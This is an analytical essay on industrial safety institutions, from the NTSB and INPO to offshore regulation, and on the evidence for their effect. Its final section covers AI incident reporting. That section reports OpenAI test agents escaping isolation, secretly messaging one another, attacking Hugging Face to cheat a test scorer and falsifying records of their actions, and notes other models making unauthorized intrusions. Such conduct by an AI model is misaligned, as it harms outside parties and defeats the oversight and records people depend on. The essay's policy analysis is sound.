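The separate safety regulator did not last. After the spill, the Interior Department broke up its old offshore agency, which had leased the seabed, collected the revenue and policed safety, and gave the safety work to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The department made these changes by secretarial order, and on July 10, 2026, Secretary Doug Burgum signed another that merged the safety bureau with the leasing bureau.

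The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work and that companies' operational failures, not the old agency's structure, were the main cause of the spill. Graham and Reilly had told Congress that political pressure for leasing revenue often led the old agency to put revenue and permits ahead of safety. The 2026 order addresses part of this problem by keeping revenue collection separate. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists still objected that the order reversed key reforms.

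Sixteen years after Deepwater Horizon, the government is dismantling the separate bureau that enforced the safety regulations adopted since the spill. The order leaves those regulations in full force, including the mandatory safety management systems that the API had resisted.

### Conditions for creating an institution

A standing learning institution is easier to create when a design already exists, a sponsor backs it, an accident at one company hurts the others, and the companies face a credible threat of harsher regulation. None of these conditions is enough alone, and some institutions were created without one or more of them.

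A ready design lets people act before attention fades. The utilities announced their plan for INPO three months after Three Mile Island, and Congress had the NTSB to copy when it created the CSB. But having a design does not ensure that it will be fully adopted. The oil spill commission had INPO as a detailed model and advice from INPO's staff, but the industry adopted only parts of that model.

A sponsor is someone with the authority and desire to get the institution built. In 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive, killing 129 people. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who headed the nuclear Navy, told his staff to set up a system to prevent another such accident. Within 54 days of the sinking, the Navy had SUBSAFE, a program that certifies submarines' hulls and critical systems and audits the work done on them. The oil spill commission was also a prestigious sponsor, but it couldn't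 order anyone to build an institute. The API had the means to build an institute and created one that it could run itself.

Shared fate helped create INPO, but public bodies can be created without it. Congress didn't need chemical companies to feel responsible for one another before it created the CSB, and the Navy owned all its submarines, so it didn't need separate owners to cooperate. Oil companies did share the costs of the drilling halt, but the halt was temporary, and the commission admitted that the country could not realistically give up offshore oil soon. Utilities in 1979 had more reason to fear that the country would give up nuclear power.

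The threat of regulation also helps explain why the utilities founded INPO. The electric utilities faced no such threat over coal ash, and their plan for it was weak. Offshore oil fits this pattern less well, because the government carried out its threat by making safety management systems mandatory in the autumn of 2010, before the center existed. A threat may work best while companies still think they can avoid it, though one case is thin evidence for this.

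### Conditions for keeping one

An institution's survival seems to depend on a statute, secure funding, protected members, a steady supply of cases, and people outside it who will defend it.

A statute can help an institution survive, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The CSB survived because it had one, while the CSRB and the offshore safety bureau were vulnerable without one. The Air Safety Board lasted only two years despite its statute, and INPO has lasted 47 years without one of its own.

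INPO's funding is unusually secure. Each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns, and INPO's own board approves the budget. That budget was $99 million in 2010, about seven times what the CSB gets now. Industry funding is not always this reliable. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, oil companies created the Marine Spill Response Corporation and promised large sums for research into cleaning up spills, but the commission found that they soon forgot those promises. The CSB, however, has survived without secure funding.

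Protecting members from dismissal would have helped the CSRB, but the same protection did not keep the CSB's seats filled. INPO's president has no special legal protection, yet Zack Pate, as president, could condemn Philadelphia Electric's management. He could do this because most other utilities wanted a strict INPO, and a law can't create that kind of support.

A steady supply of cases keeps the NTSB's staff busy between famous accidents. SUBSAFE has lasted without regular disasters to study. By 2011 the Navy had not lost any SUBSAFE-certified submarines, whereas between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. Certification and audits give the program regular work, much as plant visits do for INPO. An institution that learns from accidents also needs access to the cases. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996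 and 2009, so an offshore institute would have had plenty to study if every company had taken part.

The NTSB has strong support from victims' families and pilots' unions, and the CSB has strong support in Congress. The offshore safety bureau also had defenders, including former investigators who warned against its merger, but they made little difference because the secretary could merge the bureaus by signing an order.

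A simpler explanation for most of these cases is that a body tends to last if nobody can close it alone, or if closing it would hurt those who could. The president can't close the CSB alone, and utilities would be worse off if they left INPO. The CSRB, the offshore safety bureau and the Air Safety Board had no such protection. The Navy could presumably end SUBSAFE by itself, but it would also suffer the loss if another submarine sank.

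### Looking mostly at survivors

These conclusions come mainly from bodies that survived long enough to be studied. This is a serious problem because a feature that survivors share may be just as common among the bodies that failed. Suppose disasters had produced 20 bodies with a statute and 20 without, and half of each group had closed. A researcher who looked only at the survivors would find ten with a statute and could write a persuasive history of how the law had protected each one, even though the statute had made no difference.

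The oil spill commission knew that self-policing can fail. Besides INPO and SUBSAFE, it discussed the coal ash plan and a voluntary program that the Securities and Exchange Commission started in 2004, which left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". But the commission chose these examples to make an argument about regulation, so they are not a representative sample of failures.

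Cases where nobody created a body are even harder to find. A fairer test would take every major disaster in several industries over a fixed period, record what each one left behind, and check again decades later. In a similar study, Birkland measured how much political attention changed after each event, but not whether institutions survived. Also, with nine conditions and only about ten cases to test them on, several explanations could fit the evidence equally well.

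## Do these institutions make their industries safer?

American nuclear plants and airlines both became much safer after INPO and the NTSB were founded. It is harder to show that either institution caused the improvement, because much else changed in the same years. After Three Mile Island the NRC tightened its rules, utilities bought training simulators, and engineers gained decades of experience with the same reactors. Airlines replaced old aircraft with more reliable ones, and the FAA required equipment that warns pilots when they are flying toward the ground. Each of these changes would probably have prevented some accidents by itself.

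### What a fair comparison would need

The best way to isolate an institution's effect would be to compare its members with similar companies outside it over the same period. Economists call a common version of this method difference-in-differences. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell by four a year at plants that joined an institute and by three a year at plants that didn't. The institute's effect would be a reduction of one shutdown a year, provided the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

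Nobody can compare INPO's members with non-members, because every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident, so there is no group of airlines outside its reach to serve as a comparison either. Comparing the United States with other countries helps little, because most countries with large airlines have their own investigators, who follow Annex 13.

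A researcher could still learn something by comparing INPO's members with one another. INPO's teams visit plants in turn, so at any time some have just been evaluated and others are waiting. If the evaluations work, mistakes should become less common after the team leaves. A researcher could also follow plants that narrowly earned or narrowly missed a good grade, but INPO keeps the grades secret, so outsiders can't run this test. The start-ups that have stayed out of INPO may eventually provide a comparison group, though their reactors will differ from existing ones in many other ways.

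Severe accidents are also too rare to settle the question. As Camacho points out, the United States hasn't had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before that accident and have run for very roughly 4,500 since. This is some evidence that the risk fell, but it isn't conclusive. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, and one accident was going to happen in those 4,900 reactor-years, the chance of its happening in the first 400 would be about 8 percent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence that the risk fell, since the accident is the reason for dividing the record in 1979.

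### Nuclear plants since Three Mile Island

Researchers therefore study events that happen more often. One is the scram, an emergency reactor shutdown, which stresses the equipment and often means something else has gone wrong. In 2010, Jim Ellis of INPO told the oil spill commission that the typical plant had gone from seven automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s to none. The NRC's count of significant events, the ones it considers most serious, also fell steeply from the late 1980s.

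The third common measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of the most it could produce. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article by consultants to the industry, gives the American average as 48 percent in 1971 and 90 percent in the decade to about 2011. Most of the rise came between 1985 and 2000. According to the federal Energy Information Administration, the average was about 56 percent in 1980, 58 percent in 1985, 66 percent in 1990, 77 percent in 1995 and 88 percent in 2000.

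This timing is compatible with INPO having helped. The capacity factor hardly moved during INPO's first five years, when some members were still challenging its authority. But in the late 1980s and 1990s, many new reactors were also getting past their early faults, and the changes the NRC had ordered after the accident were in place.

The capacity factor is also a weak measure of safety. After the accident, plants extended the planned time between refuelings from 12 months to 18, which let them produce more electricity without necessarily being safer. A plant can even raise its capacity factor by putting off necessary work. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Both the NRC and INPO had been inspecting the plant for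 years, and it had seemed to be performing well.

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied reductions in the risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island. Its hazard model estimates how likely a running reactor is to stop at any given moment. This risk is a closer measure of safety than the capacity factor, because most unplanned outages begin with a scram. But the accident frightened managers and led to INPO and stricter regulation at almost the same time, so a study that compares the years before and after it can't separate INPO's effect from the others.

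Khan (1998) tried to model INPO's contribution directly in *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at MIT. The thesis combines a new computer simulation of how information flows between INPO and the industry with an existing simulation of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output in the model.

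The thesis is useful for showing how lessons from one plant could improve another. It is much weaker evidence that they did, because a simulation's results follow from its assumptions. If the modeler assumes that plants use the lessons INPO sends them, the simulated plants will improve. Khan considered the enlarged model a more accurate picture of what utilities learn from INPO, but it did not compare real plants with and without INPO.

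### What happened when reactors changed hands

Ownership is a rival explanation that researchers can test more directly. For decades, regulated utilities owned all the country's commercial reactors. State regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so a utility lost little if a reactor stood idle. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent companies, which earned money from a reactor only when it ran.

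Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared reactors across these changes, using 40 years of monthly records. They found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. In an earlier version, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. INPO's evaluations can't easily explain the difference, since INPO evaluated both the reactors that utilities sold and the ones they kept.

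Some policymakers had feared that companies under pressure to make money would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used a difference-in-differences comparison and concluded that safety improved after the plants were sold. The measures included scrams, fires and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. In a summary for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), Hausman acknowledged that the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but said they held up under several versions of the analysis.

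These findings have held up less well since. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a reanalysis of research in this area, corrected perceived errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on scrams. The effect was no longer statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. So the ownership studies provide good evidence about output but doubtful evidence about safety. Researchers had dozens of reactors in each group and still couldn't agree on whether the sales made plants safer. INPO's effect is likely even harder to establish because it has no comparison group.

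The sales also cannot explain all of the rise in the average capacity factor, which began more than a decade before utilities sold the first reactors in 1999.

Regulation is a better candidate for the earlier years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that went through longer licensing reviews had lower rates of reportable safety events once they were running, even after controlling for many other differences. This suggests that close regulatory scrutiny before a plant opens may have lasting benefits. But review length was not random. State governments intervened in only some cases, and a utility that expected a hard review may have built a better plant.

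### What the NTSB's acceptance rate measures

American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 until the collision near Washington. Better aircraft, the FAA's rules and the joint work of airlines and the FAA in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team all contributed to this record, so we can't tell from it how much the NTSB contributed. The board usually cites the share of its closed recommendations that recipients have carried out, which is 82 percent.

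That percentage has barely moved for decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it at 80.5 percent in 1988 and 82.2 percent in 2008. The figures are so steady that each is probably a running total, which includes thousands of old recommendations and so changes little after a good or bad year. Single years vary much more. In 2025 the board judged the response acceptable in 90 percent of the cases it closed as either acceptable or unacceptable, but in only 9 of 15 for the FAA.

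A fairer method is to follow one group of recommendations from the start. The board issued 187 on aviation between 2015 and 2019. By the end of January 2025, recipients had carried out 80 of them, or 43 percent, in a way the board accepted. The board had closed 29 as unacceptable and a few for other reasons, and 69 were still open. Recipients had sent promising replies to most of the open ones, so the final rate will be higher, but reaching it takes many years.

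News21, a student journalism project that worked with the Center for Public Integrity, also found slow progress in about 2010. It reported that highway agencies took almost eight years on average to comply with a recommendation, and that the FAA and the aviation industry took nearly four. It also found that the average for all recipients had risen over the previous decade from a historical 3.4 years to 5.4. These averages are probably too low, because they can't include recommendations that nobody has carried out yet.

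Many of the hardest cases involve the FAA. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000. Four-fifths went to the FAA, and nearly a quarter of those had ended with an unacceptable response or had been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Not all of these were refusals, since the board sometimes replaces a recommendation with a better one. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, pointed out that a costly rule has to pass a formal cost-benefit analysis.

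Refusing an NTSB recommendation can be reasonable. The Transportation Department told News21 that the board had once asked for a cockpit warning of runway collisions before the technology existed. But the board has also asked since 2016 for flight data recorders on charter flights and air taxis. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the board to repeat its concerns, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Recorders would have let companies notice dangerous flying earlier and investigators learn more afterward, though they would not necessarily have saved these people.

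### Why acceptance is not the same as safety

An accepted recommendation means that the recipient reported doing something the NTSB wanted. Under definitions the board published in the late 2000s, it could close a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's response indicated that the action was complete. The board also said it did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote in its latest annual report that the agency's full impact is hard to quantify because success means something didn't happen.

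The acceptance rate also depends on what the board recommends. A board could reach 100 percent by recommending only cheap changes that companies already planned to make. One that recommends expensive and important changes will probably have a lower rate but may save more lives.

Even a change that addresses the right hazard may not work. After a railcar caught fire near Philadelphia in February 2025, the transit agency SEPTA took steps to reduce the risk in that fleet. Four more of its railcars caught fire that year, two of them after those first steps. In September, the NTSB issued three urgent recommendations.

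Counting only the NTSB's formal recommendations misses other safety improvements. In 2025, the board recorded 356 "safety actions", which are improvements that companies or agencies made without a formal recommendation. After two houses in Jackson, Mississippi, exploded within days of each other in January 2024, the gas company found 2,206 underground leaks there and reported repairing them all. Those repairs are much more direct evidence of improved safety than a letter agreeing to act. But the company would surely have looked for leaks after its pipes destroyed homes, even without the NTSB, so we can't credit the board with all the repairs.

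Even changing the rules for answering recommendations may not bring the desired result. To get the FAA to act faster on the board's advice, GAO (1996) recommended that the FAA include target dates in its first replies. The GAO later closed this recommendation as implemented. But News21's figures for the following decade show recipients taking longer, although they cover many organizations besides the FAA.

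In some cases we can trace the board's effect without statistics. In 2018 the FAA banned a type of open-door helicopter flight three days after the board made an urgent recommendation about harnesses that passengers couldn't quickly release. In 2025 the FAA closed the helicopter route near Washington just as quickly. These changes removed specific dangers, and their timing makes it very likely that the board's recommendations caused or at least hastened them.

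The NTSB commissioned the research organization RAND to study how the board staffed and ran its aviation investigations. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), RAND reported that investigators were overworked and had too little training. It also warned of conflicts of interest in the party system and called for the board to make more use of independent experts. A tired investigator may miss a cause and then recommend the wrong change. But RAND did not estimate how many accidents the investigations prevented.

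### Do companies learn from accidents at all?

All these institutions assume that companies can learn from failures, including failures elsewhere. Researchers can test this assumption more easily than they can measure the effect of a single institution, because companies differ in how many accidents they have had.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan used statistical models and data on accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997 to test whether an American airline's earlier mishaps predicted its later accident rate. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes make people look more deeply, whereas a run of similar events encourages them to blame the pilot and stop. The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies'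 experience and from general improvements in technology.

This finding is encouraging for the NTSB, whose reports usually list several causes. The main weakness of the evidence is that accidents are not randomly distributed among airlines. An airline with varied mishaps may differ from others in its routes, aircraft or willingness to report incidents, and the models can adjust only for differences the researchers measured.

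Peter Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) compared the accident histories of American coal mines over time. It found that mining companies learned from earlier disasters, both their own and other companies', how to prevent new ones. Institutions that spread lessons, such as INPO, are useful only if companies can learn from each other's disasters, and this result supports that assumption. But Congress and federal mine inspectors often respond to a disaster with stricter rules for every mine, so some of what looks like companies learning from each other may be companies obeying the same new rules.

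Neither study tested whether companies learn more when a permanent body collects the lessons. Airlines and coal mines both had federal investigators throughout the years studied, so there was no period without them for comparison.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides a comparison group that nuclear power lacks, because many chemical companies never joined their industry's safety program. The American trade association started the program, called Responsible Care, after Bhopal, and its members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and the handling of chemicals. As with the nuclear utilities, one company's accident had damaged the whole industry's reputation. But for years the program had no outside inspectors, and the association didn't expel members for breaking the codes.

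Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic chemical releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and adjusted for size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and the results suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high pollution had been more likely to join, perhaps because they needed a good reputation more.

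King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. That fits what we know about INPO, whose members face sanctions. But King and Lenox measured pollution, and a company that legally releases a lot of toxic waste may still be good at preventing explosions.

In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Companies choose whether to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used differences in the pressure that regulators put on companies over pollution. This pressure affected the decision to join but, they argued, not the number of accidents. If that assumption is wrong, so is the estimate, and an effect this large is reason for a little suspicion. Still, a voluntary program with weak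 sanctions may prevent accidents even if it does little about pollution, because an explosion does great damage to the company that has it, whereas other people bear much of the harm from pollution.

### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

| Claim | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants and airlines became safer | Very strong | Several measures improved over decades |
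| Some NTSB recommendations removed specific dangers | Strong | We can trace the change to the recommendation |
| Companies learn from their own and others' accidents | Moderate | Studies of two industries agree, but other causes are possible |
| INPO made nuclear plants safer | Moderate to weak | The mechanism and timing fit, but there is no comparison group |
| Self-regulation fails without sanctions | Weak for accidents, stronger for pollution | Studies of Responsible Care reached different results |
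| INPO or the NTSB prevented a particular share of accidents | Very weak | Nobody has a credible estimate |

Both bodies could be worth their cost even if their effects were too small for these methods to detect, so the lack of an estimate is not a good argument for closing either. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from a simple scram costs about $10 million. At that price, preventing ten scrams a year across about 100 reactors would have saved enough to cover INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million. The Transportation Department values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses new rules, so the NTSB would justify its $145 million budget by preventing about 11 deaths a year across all forms of transport. These calculations leave out what companies spend on following the advice, which may be much more than the institutions cost.

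## Who investigates AI incidents now?

No public body in the United States has the job of investigating AI incidents as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly investigate themselves and decide whether to let anyone else look. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

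### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly between July 11 and 13. Many had been given impossible exercises, and they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

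OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to find evidence implicating its own agents on July 20, and it told the public on July 21.

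There had been earlier signs. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that agents had first got past the company's internet restrictions on May 26, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. After the July alarm, OpenAI paused some tests. It fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access to an internal system, deleted the messages they had left there, and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents were leaving one another messages in the same system. As after Davis-Besse, people had dealt with a technical fault, but the more dangerous behavior continued.

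### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, spent six days on its premises and published on August 26. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

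The agreement listed seven questions. The researchers could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how far the security breach had gone. It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

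These omissions matter because they include most of what a board would want to know about the company. The CSB's findings on exhaustion and budget cuts at Texas City are examples of such information. Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures.

Published accounts give different dates for the period under investigation. Forlini gives July 7 to 13, whereas METR and Casar give June 26 to July 13, the period OpenAI set. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access that day, and July 13 because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. But almost all the records the researchers read date from July 7 or later, so the shorter period fairly describes what they studied. Both periods leave out the message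 boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

The researchers had planned to spend only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received the evidence in stages. Most of it was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
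|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message entries at first, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | The researchers could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts | They found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | They found that agents had falsified records of their own actions |

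OpenAI supplied the complete set of message entries only late on the last day of the first visit. On August 3 the researchers proposed collecting more data, but OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because assembling the rest would take much longer. The researchers then took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could identify the author of only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity, and then collected more data.

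If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed the falsified records, which appeared in about 7 percent of the final transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but it could have declined. The NTSB can inspect a company's records without an invitation.

### What the researchers could not see or print

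OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

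About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the researchers couldn't run experiments on it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also run the other 5 percent or so of the attacking agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A model under investigation therefore did much of the analysis, which the NTSB does not let the parties to its investigations do.

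METR also disclosed a conflict of its own. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and it acknowledged that this had influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction. Any investigator that needs a company's invitation has a similar incentive to soften its findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report is not gentle. For example, the researchers searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though a handful had briefly considered it.

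Casar objected to "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access, and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. He also listed unanswered questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident. He wanted answers by September 15, but a single member of Congress can't compel a company to give them.

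### Which of the five steps were missing

The incident was detected late, and the victim noticed it before the company responsible did. The investigation explained clearly what the agents had done, but its account of why OpenAI had let it happen was weak.

There were no independent recommendations. None of the seven questions were about what OpenAI should change, and the agreement did not cover its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI chose its own remedies, including closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and better isolation of models during tests. These may be the right changes, but nobody outside the company had the job of assessing them.

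There was no outside follow-up either. The NTSB keeps an open file on each of its recommendations, but no outside body would have one on OpenAI's promised changes if the company dropped one next year. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack, but a prosecutor looks mainly for violations of the law, and a violation may be hard to find here. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult when an AI system acted by itself.

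Sharing the findings went best. Hugging Face published a technical account on July 29, and OpenAI and the outside researchers published theirs on August 26. Any developer could read all three within seven weeks of the attack, much sooner than the NTSB publishes a final report. But no one was required to read them or to check whether the same thing could happen in another company's tests.

### Why the hack fell below California's threshold

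California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law covers a short list of incidents, such as dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation, and incidents that cause death or injury. The hack began in an evaluation and injured nobody. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, lawmakers weakened a requirement to report hacking before they passed the bill, so that it applies only when someone suffers physical harm. The California Assembly's analysis shows that they also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

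Deception was probably the closest match, because agents had falsified records of what they did. But they did so during a test, and the researchers found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Snow also gave the state's classification five days before the outside researchers' third visit to OpenAI, when they first learned one of the most relevant facts about the incident, that a falsification had succeeded.

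The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable because an office that received every minor breach might overlook the serious ones, as the NRC did with its event reports before Three Mile Island. But a threshold based mainly on injury excludes most near misses, and developers are most likely to first see a new model misbehave during an evaluation. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the standard.

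Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stronger bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for the state to strengthen SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### Who must report what in December 2026

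| Arrangement | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Must anyone independent investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | No |
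| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| White House task force | Incidents involving their models, though no law requires it | Federal officials, through a process still in development | Immediately | No |
| US and UK government AI institutes | No known duty | – | – | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only what members have agreed to share | Other members | No published deadline | No |
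| METR's investigations | Whatever the company agrees to provide | METR | By agreement | Only if the company agrees |

New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline, but only for incidents their laws cover. New York's original bill would have required reports when there was merely a potential for serious harm, but the final act and the Illinois law use essentially California's definition.

A reporting deadline also has no effect until someone discovers the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Most of the delay came before any reporting period would have started. In another case, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that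 an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### The European Union can demand documents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Specialists disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably leaves out the hack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the hack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches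 among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, a power that the American arrangements lack. It can fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

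In October the Commission disclosed that its AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, so they may include some subjects that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation.

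This is a regulator checking compliance, although Fischer and Presta call it an investigation, and it need not end in a public account of what went wrong. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. GovAI recommends both, along with mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That last requirement would have covered the Hugging Face hack, even though nobody was hurt.

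### The White House asks for immediate reports

No federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents escape. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The department didn't process any of them. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

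The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delays in reporting. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The companies' main commitment is an accord they signed with the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

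The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that comes much closer to what learning from AI incidents would require. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that worked with the CSRB. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. The Hugging Face hack would almost certainly count, and OpenAI's trouble in June and early July probably would too.

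The guidance, which is voluntary, also defines a control near miss and gives developers channels for reporting both kinds of event to the three agencies. It advises companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, find root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The advice about restarting is sound, since OpenAI had restarted its tests on July 7 with agents still able to communicate.

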